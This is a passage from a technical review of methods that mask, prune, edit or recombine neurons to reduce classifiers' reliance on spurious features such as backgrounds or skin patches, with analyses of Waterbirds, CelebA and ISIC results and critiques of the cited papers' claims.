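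You and colleagues also tried two alternatives to zeroing the selected channels' weights. Replacing the weights with small random values had much the same effect as zeroing them, while adding noise to them generally had a smaller effect. They did not zero equal numbers of randomly chosen channels for comparison, so their results cannot show that the effect is specific to the selected channels.

The experiments by You et al. don't show that core and spurious features are in separate neurons. Masking a neuron that carries only the background should help minority groups, because the background misleads the network on those images. But masking generally lowered accuracy on minority training images and barely changed it on minority test images. The masked channels could carry core features, mixtures of core and spurious features, or details of particular training photographs. Ranking channels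 by gradient or weight size finds influential ones without showing what they respond to. You et al. obtained large gains in worst-group test accuracy by training the whole network further, not by masking alone.

### Discarding more than half of the layer

All these masks were small except the learned ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, discarded between 55% and 95% of the last-layer neurons. They chose them with a method that first rescales each neuron separately:

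$$t(z_i) = \gamma_i (z_i - \beta_i) + \beta_i$$

A coefficient $\gamma_i$ of 1 leaves neuron $i$ unchanged, and a coefficient of 0 fixes it at the constant $\beta_i$, which is a form of masking. The method learns $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ by moving each class's activations towards an estimate of their average on data without the spurious correlation. It estimates this average without group labels, by splitting each class into images whose activations are closest to their own class's average and images whose activations are closer to another class's average.

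The linear model shows what happens to a mixed neuron. Suppose bird and background are independent, and let $z_i = a_i c + b_i s$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The target for each bird is then $a_i c$. Minimising the squared distance to it, and leaving out the penalty that Li and colleagues place on the coefficients, gives

$$\gamma_i = \frac{a_i^2}{a_i^2 + b_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Without noise, the scaling factor in the constructed example is 1 for the core neuron, 0 for the background neuron and 0.31 for the mixed neuron $0.8c + 1.2s$. Rescaling therefore reduces the mixed neuron's responses to the background and the bird by 69% each.

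When Li and colleagues discarded the neurons with the lowest coefficients, worst-group and mean accuracy were both higher than when they discarded the same share at random. They take this as confirmation that low coefficients mark spurious features. The random comparison is a useful control that the other experiments lack, but it does not establish their claim. The formula also gives a coefficient of 0 to a neuron that carries only noise. Discarding such neurons would do less damage than discarding random ones, so the same result could occur even if none of the discarded neurons carried the background.

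We can also learn little from the curves about masking without retraining. Li and colleagues do not say which classifier they used or whether they refitted it after discarding neurons, and they plot the curves without reporting the numerical values.

They give a clearer answer in a separate comparison of classifiers, in which they rescaled the neurons instead of discarding them. On Waterbirds, rescaling left the original classifier's worst-group accuracy unchanged at 73.99%, while a new classifier trained on the rescaled activations reached 91.43%. They also tested CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. There, rescaling raised the original classifier's worst-group accuracy from 57.06% to 64.09%, less than a third of the gain with a new classifier, which reached 79.74%.

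Another table in the same paper conflicts with this, probably because of a labeling mistake. It lists 91.12% on Waterbirds as the result for the original classifier on rescaled activations, but 91.12% is also the main reported result for the complete method, which includes training a new classifier.

### Is direct masking catastrophic?

Ahsan and colleagues did not test their claim that muting a network's neurons directly "would decrease performance catastrophically". They cite a 2023 paper by Le and colleagues as evidence that the neurons carry both core and spurious features, but the heatmaps in that paper don't measure the effect of masking them.

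Most of the measured changes in accuracy are far from catastrophic. When Le et al. masked high-scoring neurons, no group lost more than two points. When You et al. zeroed up to three channels in their tests on new images, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points in any group. Their largest change, about 21 points, was in training accuracy on one minority group. Learning a mask without the benign patched images lowered accuracy by eight points in one group and six in another. The fall from 92% to 18% was catastrophic, but that mask was learned on data in which the patch identified the class perfectly.

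None of these experiments masked the mixed neurons as a set, so the results do not refute the claim. Le et al. removed the neurons that respond mostly to the patch and kept those in the middle range. You et al. removed a few channels without knowing what they carried. Accuracy could fall much further if every ISIC neuron with a score above 0.2 were masked, because that would include the mixed neurons and most of the layer.

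Accuracy in such a test could also drop sharply because zeroing neurons shifts the class scores. Replacing the masked neurons' values with group-balanced averages, as described earlier, would avoid most of this shift. Any remaining drop would then come from missing information or from weights that no longer suit the unmasked neurons.

One could test the claim by masking neurons in order of their spurious score, starting with the highest, and measuring accuracy in all four groups after every few neurons. Repeating this many times in random order would provide random masks of equal size to compare with each targeted mask. It would also help to include random masks matched for the neurons' average contribution to the class scores, because removing very active neurons may do more damage regardless of which features they carry.

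It is useful to measure how well the network distinguishes benign from malignant lesions separately for images with patches and images without them. The measure should cover all possible thresholds, so that a general shift towards one answer doesn't count as a gain or a loss. If patch and lesion are in separate neurons, masking the highest-scoring neurons first should reduce the effect of the patch while leaving this ability almost intact. If most neurons are mixed, the ability should decline from early on, perhaps as fast as with random masks or faster. If Ahsan and colleagues are right, it should collapse while the mask is still small.

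The test groups would also have to be large enough to detect a change in accuracy. Ahsan and colleagues test on 100 images per group, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points for an accuracy near 50%. Le and colleagues have 821 images in each malignant group, which reduces the margin to about 3.4 points. Researchers can detect smaller changes by testing the same images before and after masking, if they report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

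## Why do some masking methods still raise worst-group accuracy?

Masking a few neurons in an ISIC model without retraining raised worst-group accuracy by only three points, but reported gains are 20 points or more for methods that also refit the last layer. The clearest evidence comes from NeuronTune, because Zheng and colleagues also ran the same retraining without the mask. In both versions, they froze the feature extractor and retrained the last layer on the original, biased training data, sampling equally from each class. They used two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, one of the text datasets, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation.

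| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, retraining only | Worst group, masking and retraining | Average, ordinary training | Average, masking and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% | 95.6% | 92.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% | 89.2% |

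The mask accounts for about half of the worst-group gain on Waterbirds (9.5 of 19.6 points) and most of it on CelebA (29.2 of 35.9 points). On MultiNLI, retraining alone lowered worst-group accuracy, and the mask raised it by more than that loss. On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain came from retraining with equal numbers of examples from each class, and the mask added less than a point.

The choice of neurons matters. When Zheng and colleagues chose neurons with training images, they got 78.0% on Waterbirds and 42.0% on MultiNLI, both lower than retraining with no mask. So masking doesn't help merely by making the last layer smaller. They did not test random masks of the same size, which would have shown more directly how much the choice matters.

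NeuronTune is also competitive with methods that use more information. Compared with DFR, which needs group labels, its worst-group accuracy is about the same on Waterbirds (92.2% against 92.4%) but lower on CelebA (83.1% against 87.0%). Its advantage is largest when no group labels are available, even for choosing settings. Zheng and colleagues report that without them, NeuronTune reached 83.0% on CelebA, compared with 52.3% for JTT and 68.7% for AFR, two methods that give more weight to images the network handles badly.

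### What the other groups lose

Average accuracy fell on all four datasets. Because the groups differ in size, a small drop in average accuracy can involve more images than a large gain in the worst group. The CelebA test set has 19,962 images, but only 180 show blond men. If blond men were the worst group both before and after, the rise in worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 83.1% means about 65 more correct answers. Average accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 720 images, so the other three groups together must have lost about 780 correct answers, or 4% of their images.

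This trade made the network worse if mistakes on blond men matter as much as mistakes on anyone else, but much better if the aim is similar accuracy for every group. Zheng and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group, so we can't tell which of the other groups lost the most accuracy.

They attribute the loss mainly to images from different classes that share a spurious feature, when the network's activations don't separate those classes well. Similarly, the majority groups in the constructed example lose accuracy because the background no longer makes up for weak evidence about the bird.

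### What NeuronTune's theorem proves

Zheng and colleagues also give a theorem intended to explain why the method works. It uses a linear network in which the core component determines the label, apart from some noise. The spurious component agrees with the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Ordinary training on such data gives a core coefficient $A$ and a spurious coefficient $B$ of

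$$A = 1 - z, \qquad B = z, \qquad z = \frac{2p-1}{1+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the variance of the noise in the spurious component divided by the variance of the noise between the core component and the label. An unbiased network would have $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. If the two components agree in 95% of examples and the spurious one has almost no noise, $z$ is about 0.9, so ordinary training gives $A = 0.1$ and $B = 0.9$.

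The proof then masks some neurons and retrains the last layer on the same biased data. It has two steps:

1. Retraining arrives at the same spurious coefficient as before, $B = z$, because the data have not changed and the proof treats the best value of $B$ as depending only on the data.
2. Every neuron responds about equally to the core and spurious components, which in the notation used earlier means $a_i \approx b_i$. This is an assumption. It implies that $A = \sum_i w_i a_i$ is about equal to $B = \sum_i w_i b_i$, so $A$ is now also about $z$.

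In the example, masking and retraining therefore raise the core coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 and leave the spurious coefficient at 0.9. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this brings the network closer to the unbiased one and that NeuronTune "is guaranteed to outperform the ERM-trained model".

This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The margin on minority images, $A - B$, rises from −0.8 to about 0, at which point the network classifies about half of them correctly. That is better than before, but it cannot explain a worst-group accuracy of 92%.

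The premises also contradict each other. If $a_i \approx b_i$ for every neuron, then $A$ and $B$ are about equal for any last layer, including the one from ordinary training. But in the proof, ordinary training gives $1 - z$ and $z$, which are equal only when $z$ is one half, and the proof requires $z$ to be close to 1. Large enough weights could turn small differences between $a_i$ and $b_i$ into a large difference between $A$ and $B$, but then the same could happen after retraining.

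Finally, the step that raises $A$ does not depend on the mask, so the theorem gives no reason for masking to do better than retraining alone. Zheng and colleagues' experiments show a 29-point difference between the two on CelebA.

If every neuron mixes the bird and the background in the same ratio, last-layer weights that cancel the background also cancel the bird. This assumption is therefore the worst case for any method that changes only the last layer. NeuronTune succeeds on real data, which is evidence that neurons differ in how they mix the two.

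### Masking as a substitute for balanced data

A simpler explanation is that masking stops the last layer from relearning to use the background. Because the retraining data are biased, a new last layer can still lower its training loss by using any neuron that carries background information. Masking those neurons leaves only ones that carry less of this information.

In the constructed example, the classifier gets 88.5% of minority images right after masking $z_2$ and $z_3$, compared with 46% for a last layer fitted to biased data without a mask. Losing the bird signal in $z_3$ is worthwhile when the alternative is a classifier that relies on the background.

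This explanation fits the comparison with DFR on Waterbirds. DFR retrains on balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the label, and reaches about the same worst-group accuracy as NeuronTune on biased data. EvA removes connections before refitting the last layer, so the explanation could apply to it too, at least when the refitting data are biased.

If masking mainly substitutes for balanced data, it should help less when balanced data are available. Le and colleagues tested this on ISIC in 2025 by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-18 on a group-balanced set, with and without masking the neurons whose spurious scores were above 0.7.

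| Last layer | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Retrained on balanced data | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Masked, then retrained on balanced data | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

The mask raised worst-group accuracy by five points without a visible loss elsewhere. As expected, this gain is smaller than those from NeuronTune's mask on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the two masks differ too much in size and method for a close comparison. Masking can help even though, as shown earlier, it can never improve the best possible last layer, because retraining on a limited number of images may not find the best weights. Removing misleading neurons beforehand can make good weights easier to find.

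The table also shows that worst-group accuracy can rise even when the patch affects predictions as much as before. Retraining without the mask raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches by 14 points. But a patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 points before retraining and by 24 points after it. Most of the gain came from the model answering "malignant" more often in general, which also lowered accuracy on benign lesions without patches by 11 points. With the mask, the patch's effect was 21 points.

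### Why partial masking fails

Masking removes all of a neuron's core signal, so a natural compromise is to reduce the neuron's activation instead of setting it to zero. Zheng and colleagues tried this on CelebA by multiplying the flagged activations by a factor between 0 and 1. For this test, they chose the neurons using half of the validation set and retrained the last layer on the other half.

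| Factor | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full mask) | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.4 | 72.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.6 | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.8 | 73.1% | 93.8% |
| 1 (no mask) | 73.0% | 93.9% |

The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy is abrupt. Reducing the activations by 80% had no effect, while setting them to zero raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points.

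As described earlier, Zheng and colleagues explain that retraining can undo a partial mask by enlarging the weights. If the mask multiplies a neuron's output by 0.2, for example, a weight five times as large cancels the mask. Only multiplying by zero makes some classifiers unreachable through retraining.

This explanation requires retraining to run long enough for the weights to grow. With a factor of $m$, the training signal for the weight shrinks in proportion to $m$, and each change in the weight has $m$ times its usual effect on the score. The neuron's contribution therefore changes $m^2$ times as fast, which is 25 times slower for a factor of 0.2. If Zheng and colleagues had stopped too early, a factor of 0.2 would have worked partly like a mask, and its worst-group accuracy would probably have fallen somewhere between 73% and 87%. It was 71.5%, which supports their explanation. Finding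 that the flagged neurons' weights were about five times larger would be more direct evidence, but they don't report the weights.

Partial masking might therefore work if something stopped the weights from growing, such as a penalty on their size. The last layer would need a larger weight to use a neuron that has been turned down, which would increase the penalty, so training would favor other neurons. The factor would then control the trade-off that is missing from this table.

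The last row also shows that the choice of retraining data matters. Without a mask, worst-group accuracy was 73.0% after retraining on validation images but only 53.9% after retraining on training images. CelebA's validation set is no better balanced than its training set, so the gap is probably again because the network had partly memorised its training images. The mask raised worst-group accuracy by about 29 points with training images and 14 points with validation images, so some of NeuronTune's headline gain comes from compensating for poor retraining data.

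### What last-layer retraining does with mixed neurons

DFR raises worst-group accuracy without choosing neurons by what they respond to, though it does set many weights to zero. To test whether these weights belong to the spurious neurons, Le and colleagues (2025) compared the average spurious score before and after DFR for the ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Last-layer weights set to zero | Average spurious score |
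|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% → 71% | 80% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 52% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% → 76% | 89% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 37% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 20 to 60 points, but the neurons' average score for focus on spurious features hardly moved. On ISIC, the ResNet's neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8, so DFR could have kept a fifth of them with a much lower average. But the neurons it kept were about as focused on patches as the ones it dropped. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR works by changing how neurons interact and does not eliminate the spurious features.

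This casts doubt on the impression from their 2023 heatmaps, in which the neurons that responded only to patches were among those DFR had dropped. DFR had set 96% of that network's last-layer weights to zero, so almost any kind of neuron would have been easy to find among the dropped ones.

The linear model predicts recombination for mixed neurons. In the constructed example, both fits used the same neurons with the same scores, but the fit on balanced data did much better on minority images than the fit on biased data because it gave the background neuron a negative weight. A mixed neuron can therefore remain useful as long as other neurons correct it.

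However, an unchanged average doesn't prove that cancellation happened, because the average counts every retained neuron equally, whatever its weight. DFR could have kept many patch neurons but given them tiny weights, and most of the prediction could come from a few neurons that respond to the lesion. Weighting each neuron in the average by its influence on the prediction would help to distinguish these cases.

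The group accuracies from 2023 suggest another problem. Le and colleagues then applied DFR to a ResNet-50 on ISIC, with these results:

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before DFR, the network's accuracies on the two groups of malignant lesions, those with a patch and those without, were nearly equal (64.4% and 65.0%, in no particular order). After DFR, it detected 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch but only 85.8% of those without one. A doctor can't tell from a patch whether a lesion is malignant, so the network must have been using the patch.

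This is probably because Le and colleagues inserted patches into malignant images in the validation set, which DFR uses for retraining, as well as in the test set. In the retraining data, every inserted patch was therefore on a malignant lesion, and every real patch was on a benign one. If the network can distinguish inserted patches from real ones, it can use an inserted patch as a new shortcut for predicting "malignant". This would explain why both groups with patches have higher accuracy than the corresponding groups without them.

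If so, the 98.6% is weak evidence of how DFR would handle a real malignant lesion beside a real patch. The same concern applies to the rise from 37% to 71% in 2025 if the balanced data for that experiment also contained inserted patches. This is less of a concern for Waterbirds, because every bird was pasted onto its background in the same way.

The drop in accuracy on benign lesions without patches is clearer. It was 16.6 points, or about 275 more false alarms on the roughly 1,660 such images in the test set. Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy after DFR was 77.7%, because benign lesions without patches had become the worst group.

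### Masking single weights throughout the network

Masking a neuron removes everything it carries, and recombination works only if other neurons can cancel its spurious features. A third option is to mask some of the connections into the neuron, which changes what it responds to.

Suppose the layer before the last one has a unit $h_1 = c$ for the bird and a unit $h_2 = s$ for the background. The mixed neuron in the constructed example is then

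$$z_3 = 0.8\,h_1 + 1.2\,h_2.$$

Masking the connection from $h_2$ leaves $z_3 = 0.8c$, so the neuron carries only the core feature. Also masking the connection from $h_2$ to the background neuron $z_2$ keeps the core coefficient at 1.4 and reduces the spurious coefficient to zero. Accuracy is then 99.7% in every group without retraining, compared with 88.5% when both neurons are masked.

Masking single weights only works if the earlier layer has separate units for the two features. If its units were $h_1 = c + s$ and $h_2 = c - s$, the same neuron would be $z_3 = h_1 - 0.2\,h_2$, and masking either connection would leave a mixture. Masking single weights therefore moves the problem to an earlier layer, where it may be easier to solve but may also recur. The masked weights must also come before the last layer, because with two classes, masking a neuron's outgoing weights in the last layer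 is the same as masking the neuron.

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) propose a method of this kind, PruSC, which needs neither group labels nor knowledge of the spurious feature. It relies on their observation that images with the same spurious feature tend to have similar activations. When they sorted CelebA training images into eight clusters by activation, 97.3% of images matched the most common gender in their cluster, and 97.0% matched its most common hair colour. These similar figures show that both features shape the clusters, but not that gender matters more.

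PruSC works in three steps:

1. It sorts the training images into clusters and picks a subset of about 10% of them, with equal numbers from each class. The subset includes every image whose label differs from the label that dominates its cluster, since such images probably break the spurious correlation. The rest come evenly from the remaining suitable clusters.
2. It freezes all the weights and learns which ones to switch off, throughout the network.
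3. It trains the surviving weights on the same subset for a few more rounds.

The mask in the second step minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i + \beta L_{\text{con}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. Each $\pi_i$ controls how likely the mask is to keep weight $i$, so the second term encourages the mask to remove weights. The third term, the contrastive loss, moves an image's activations closer to those of images from the same class in other clusters, and away from those of images in its own cluster. On ISIC, this should draw benign lesions with patches towards benign lesions without them. Connections that carry the patch work against that aim, so the mask tends to remove them.

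To find out how much of the improvement came from the choice of images, Le and colleagues also retrained only the last layer on the same subset. They used a ResNet-50 for all of these results, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.7% (90.1%) | 34.4% (86.9%) | 74.9% (91.5%) |
| Last layer retrained on PruSC's subset | 67.7% (84.9%) | 48.8% (74.1%) | 75.5% (91.0%) |
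| PruSC | 89.7% (91.0%) | 75.1% (86.1%) | 82.5% (89.4%) |
| DFR, with group labels | 88.3% (91.3%) | 77.7% (87.4%) | 91.5% (93.7%) |

PruSC beat last-layer retraining on the same images by 22 points on CelebA and 26 on ISIC, so the images alone don't explain its success. Changing the earlier layers also helps. But PruSC both masks weights in those layers and trains the rest further, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the mask.

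PruSC's result on ISIC is also more convincing than DFR's in one respect. PruSC's training images come from the original training set, which has no malignant lesions with patches, so it could not learn that inserted patches indicate malignancy. It still raised worst-group accuracy from 34.4% to 75.1%, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. On Waterbirds, where PruSC did much worse than DFR, average accuracy dropped by about two points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs.

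Masking weights can also lower worst-group accuracy. Le and colleagues also tested DCWP, an earlier method that learns a mask using misclassified training images. DCWP raised worst-group accuracy to 73.2% on CelebA and 45.1% on ISIC, but lowered it from 74.9% to 66.4% on Waterbirds. The network had fitted about 99% of its training images, so DCWP had to use images misclassified at an earlier stage of training. As with neurons, the benefit depends on which weights the method masks, and therefore on the images used to learn the mask.

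The spurious scores support the idea that PruSC changes what the neurons respond to. When Le and colleagues applied it to the ISIC ResNet-18 in 2025, worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 73%, about the same as with DFR. But PruSC lowered the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18, while with DFR it was 0.39. PruSC removed 48% of the network's weights, including 65% of those in the last layer.

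DFR leaves every neuron's response unchanged, so it can lower the average score only by dropping high-scoring neurons. PruSC can also lower the score of a neuron it keeps, by removing connections that carry the patch. But part of the fall could come from neurons that the mask silenced completely, if the average includes them, because a neuron that highlights nothing has a score of 0. Comparing each surviving neuron's score before and after masking would show whether mixed neurons had become core neurons.

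### Changing one weight without setting it to zero

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* reports large gains from changing one last-layer weight per class. This can work even when the spurious feature is spread over many neurons, because the method replaces the weight with a value of the opposite sign instead of masking it. The neuron can then cancel the spurious signal from other neurons.

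To choose the weight, the researchers copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious feature, such as the background. They then look for the connection that contributes most to this task. Their score favours connections with large activations and gradients, and it also favours activations concentrated on few classes. In the original network, they change the corresponding weight $w_j$ to

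$$w_j' = r\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}\right) + (1-r)\,w_j$$

where $w$ is the list of all the weights for that class and $r$ controls the strength of the edit. At $r = 0$ nothing changes. At $r = 1$ the new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one.

In the constructed example, all three weights are 1, so the formula gives $w_j' = 1 - 4r$. Suppose the edit applies to the background neuron $z_2$:

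| Strength $r$ | Weight of $z_2$ | Accuracy, bird and background agree | Accuracy, they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 1 | 100.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.25 (same as masking) | 0 | 100.0% | 65.5% |
| 0.55 | −1.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 | −3 | 21.2% | 100.0% |

At a strength of 0.55, the edited neuron exactly cancels the background in the mixed neuron. One weight is enough because it can offset the combined influence of all the others. With a stronger edit, a water background pushes the prediction toward landbird, and the majority groups then have the lowest accuracy.

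The edit depends on finding a neuron that carries the background but little of the bird. Applying the edit to the mixed neuron $z_3$ instead would not raise worst-group accuracy above about 45% at any weight, because a weight negative enough to cancel the background would also cancel the bird.

The same kind of overcorrection occurred in real networks. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with different indoor and outdoor objects in the background, as the edit grew too strong, it first made cats the worst group instead of dogs and eventually ruined the classifier. At a well-chosen strength, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA.

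We can work out average accuracy from the reported gap between it and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA the average fell from 95.9% to 90.3%, a larger loss than with NeuronTune, while on MetaShift it rose from 72.9% to 78.4%. On Waterbirds it appears to have fallen from 99.7% to 95.1%, but the size of this loss is uncertain because the first figure is hard to believe. Even if the average weights each group by its share of the training data, 99.7% would require the model to classify essentially every test image outside the worst group correctly.

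The method also needs more information than its description suggests. The researchers say it works without group labels because the copy can be retrained on any data that show the spurious feature. But for CelebA they used gender labels for all 202,599 images, including the test images. They also judge an edit too strong if a different group becomes the worst, which they can only tell from each group's accuracy. The best strength ranged from 2% or less on MetaShift to 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA, so a user without group labels could easily make too strong an edit.

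In another experiment, they trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then tried to make it stop recognising one digit at a time by editing a single weight. This worked for every digit except 3. They suggest that the network has no connection used only for 3s, because all the visual features of a 3 are also present in an 8.

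## Does it help to separate the features before masking?

Masking a mixed neuron removes its response to the bird along with its response to the background. Some researchers therefore first rewrite the activations as new units that each carry one feature, then mask the units for the spurious feature. In the constructed example, with $z_2 = s$ and $z_3 = 0.8c + 1.2s$, the combination $z_3 - 1.2z_2$ equals $0.8c$ and carries only the bird. If this combination replaces $z_3$, $z_2$ can be masked without losing any of the bird signal. In a real network, such combinations are hard to find among thousands of neurons.

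### A linear autoencoder trained with group labels

After finding that it was not enough to select neurons, Darbinyan and colleagues tried recombining them. They used an autoencoder, a network that recodes its input and then reconstructs the input from the new code. Theirs is linear, so every new unit is a weighted sum of the old neurons. The code has three parts: $z_{\text{core}}$ for the bird, $z_{\text{bg}}$ for the background and $z_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else. Together they have as many units as the original layer. Training minimises

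$$L = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \text{CE}(\hat s, s) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{bg}})$$

- The first term is the classification loss for predicting the bird $y$ from $z_{\text{core}}$ with a linear layer. It draws information about the bird into that part.
- The second term does the same for the background $s$ and $z_{\text{bg}}$.
- The third term is the error in reconstructing the original activations $z$ from all three parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
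- The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures statistical dependence between two sets of variables. It penalises any overlap between the core part and the background part.

The last term would be harmful on the original training data. Bird and background agree in 95% of those images, so even a perfect code for the bird would depend on the background. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeat images from the smaller groups until all four groups are the same size. This requires group labels, and each of the roughly 55 waterbirds on land then appears about 64 times.

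They then fitted a new linear classifier on different versions of the same ResNet-50 activations:

| Input to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 60.2% | 83.1% |
| The 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Core part of the autoencoder's code | 78.7% | 91.2% |
| 20 principal components of the core part | 81.7% | 93.9% |
| All neurons, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 92.3% |

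Separating the features raised worst-group accuracy by 18.5 points, compared with 7.5 points for selecting neurons. Keeping only 20 principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) helped further, probably because the encoder had already shrunk the background directions. Doing the same on the original activations lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%.

The last row, which Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound, is only an estimate from classifiers trained on parts of the test set, and it has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The result with 20 components is indistinguishable from that estimate.

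The comparison favours the autoencoder because the two methods use different information. Selecting neurons required an outline of the bird in each image but no group labels. The autoencoder used group labels to balance its data, and its first loss term already trains a linear bird classifier on that data. Darbinyan and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on all the neurons with the same repeated images, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from separating the features and how much from balancing the groups.

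A linear code also makes no new linear classifier possible, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original neurons. It can only change which classifier the fitting procedure finds. This may explain why a classifier trained on all three parts of the code, with nothing removed, did about 6 points better in the worst group than one trained on the original neurons. The result surprised Darbinyan and colleagues, who suggest that the encoder happened to lose some background information. It is also possible that many linear classifiers fit the 4,795 training images perfectly, and the scale of the inputs affects which one the procedure finds. If the encoder shrinks the background directions, the classifier will tend to rely on them less.

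The benefit depended on the network. With DINOv2, where the rotation test had found little alignment between features and neurons, the core part did better than any selection of neurons. With RegNetY, the core part did only about as well as selection, which suggests that RegNetY's neurons already separated much of what a linear code could.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for its training. A common version has an encoder that computes the activations $h$ of a new, larger set of units, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activations from them:

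$$h = \max(0,\; W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = b_d + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each unit $j$ has its own direction $d_j$ in the original activation space, and $h_j$ is how much of that direction the decoder adds. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$$

The penalty discourages having many active units, so the model learns to describe each image with only a few. The hope is that this description will have one unit for each feature present.

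Muting unit $j$ means setting $h_j$ to zero before decoding. If the decoder's output goes to the last layer, this lowers the score for class $k$ by $h_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j)$. In the constructed example, a background unit would have a direction proportional to $(0, 1, 1.2)$. Muting the water and land units would remove $s$ from $z_2$ and $1.2s$ from $z_3$, but leave the $0.8c$ in $z_3$. The core coefficient would stay at 1.4 and the spurious coefficient would fall to zero, which would give 99.7% accuracy in every group without retraining.

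However, the sparsity penalty doesn't always favour separate units. Suppose that "waterbird" and "water" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and that the decoder's directions must also have length 1. For an image with both features, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ with separate units, but only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ with a single unit for the combination. Since 95% of waterbirds in the training data are on water, the penalty pushes an SAE trained on that data towards learning the combination. Muting such a unit would remove evidence of the bird along with the water, as masking a mixed neuron does.

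### Muting SAE units in a trained classifier

Ahsan and colleagues used SAEs to correct classifiers without retraining them. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ISIC and on Waterbirds. Their method then has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the training images' activations in the layer before the classifier, with $\lambda = 0.7$.
2. Take a small set of images with labels for the spurious feature, and calculate each SAE unit's correlation with that label.
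3. Mute the 1% of units with the highest correlations.
4. Decode the remaining units into an activation vector of the original size.
5. Pass this vector to the old last layer, with its weights unchanged.

They compared this with DFR and with SUBG, which retrains on a subsample with groups of equal size. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images from each group.

| Network and dataset | Original | SAE muting | DFR | SUBG |
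|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% |

The gain on ISIC with ResNet-50 is far larger than any from masking neurons without retraining. Average accuracy also rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, which implies that accuracy on the other three groups together rose slightly, from about 84.3% to 85.7%.

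Muting has its clearest advantage over DFR when labels are scarce. With 200 labels per group, DFR nearly caught up on ISIC with ResNet-50 (73.0% against 74.8%) and overtook muting with AlexNet (66.1% against 58.9%). This makes sense because DFR has to estimate a whole last layer from the labelled images, while muting only has to rank the units.

The weakest result is AlexNet on Waterbirds, where muting reached 50.3% even with 200 labels, while SUBG reached 72.1%. One possible reason is that the ranking is one-sided. If the label marks water, units that respond to land have negative correlations and stay active, so they still push waterbirds on land towards the wrong answer. The SAE may also have separated AlexNet's features less well.

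When Ahsan and colleagues chose the units using only benign lesions, ResNet-50 still reached 74.3% on ISIC. The patches in the benign images are real, while those in the malignant test images were probably inserted, as in Le and colleagues' work. Units chosen for their response to real patches therefore also controlled the network's response to the patches on malignant lesions, so it is unlikely that the method only learned to recognise inserted patches.

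### What the results leave open

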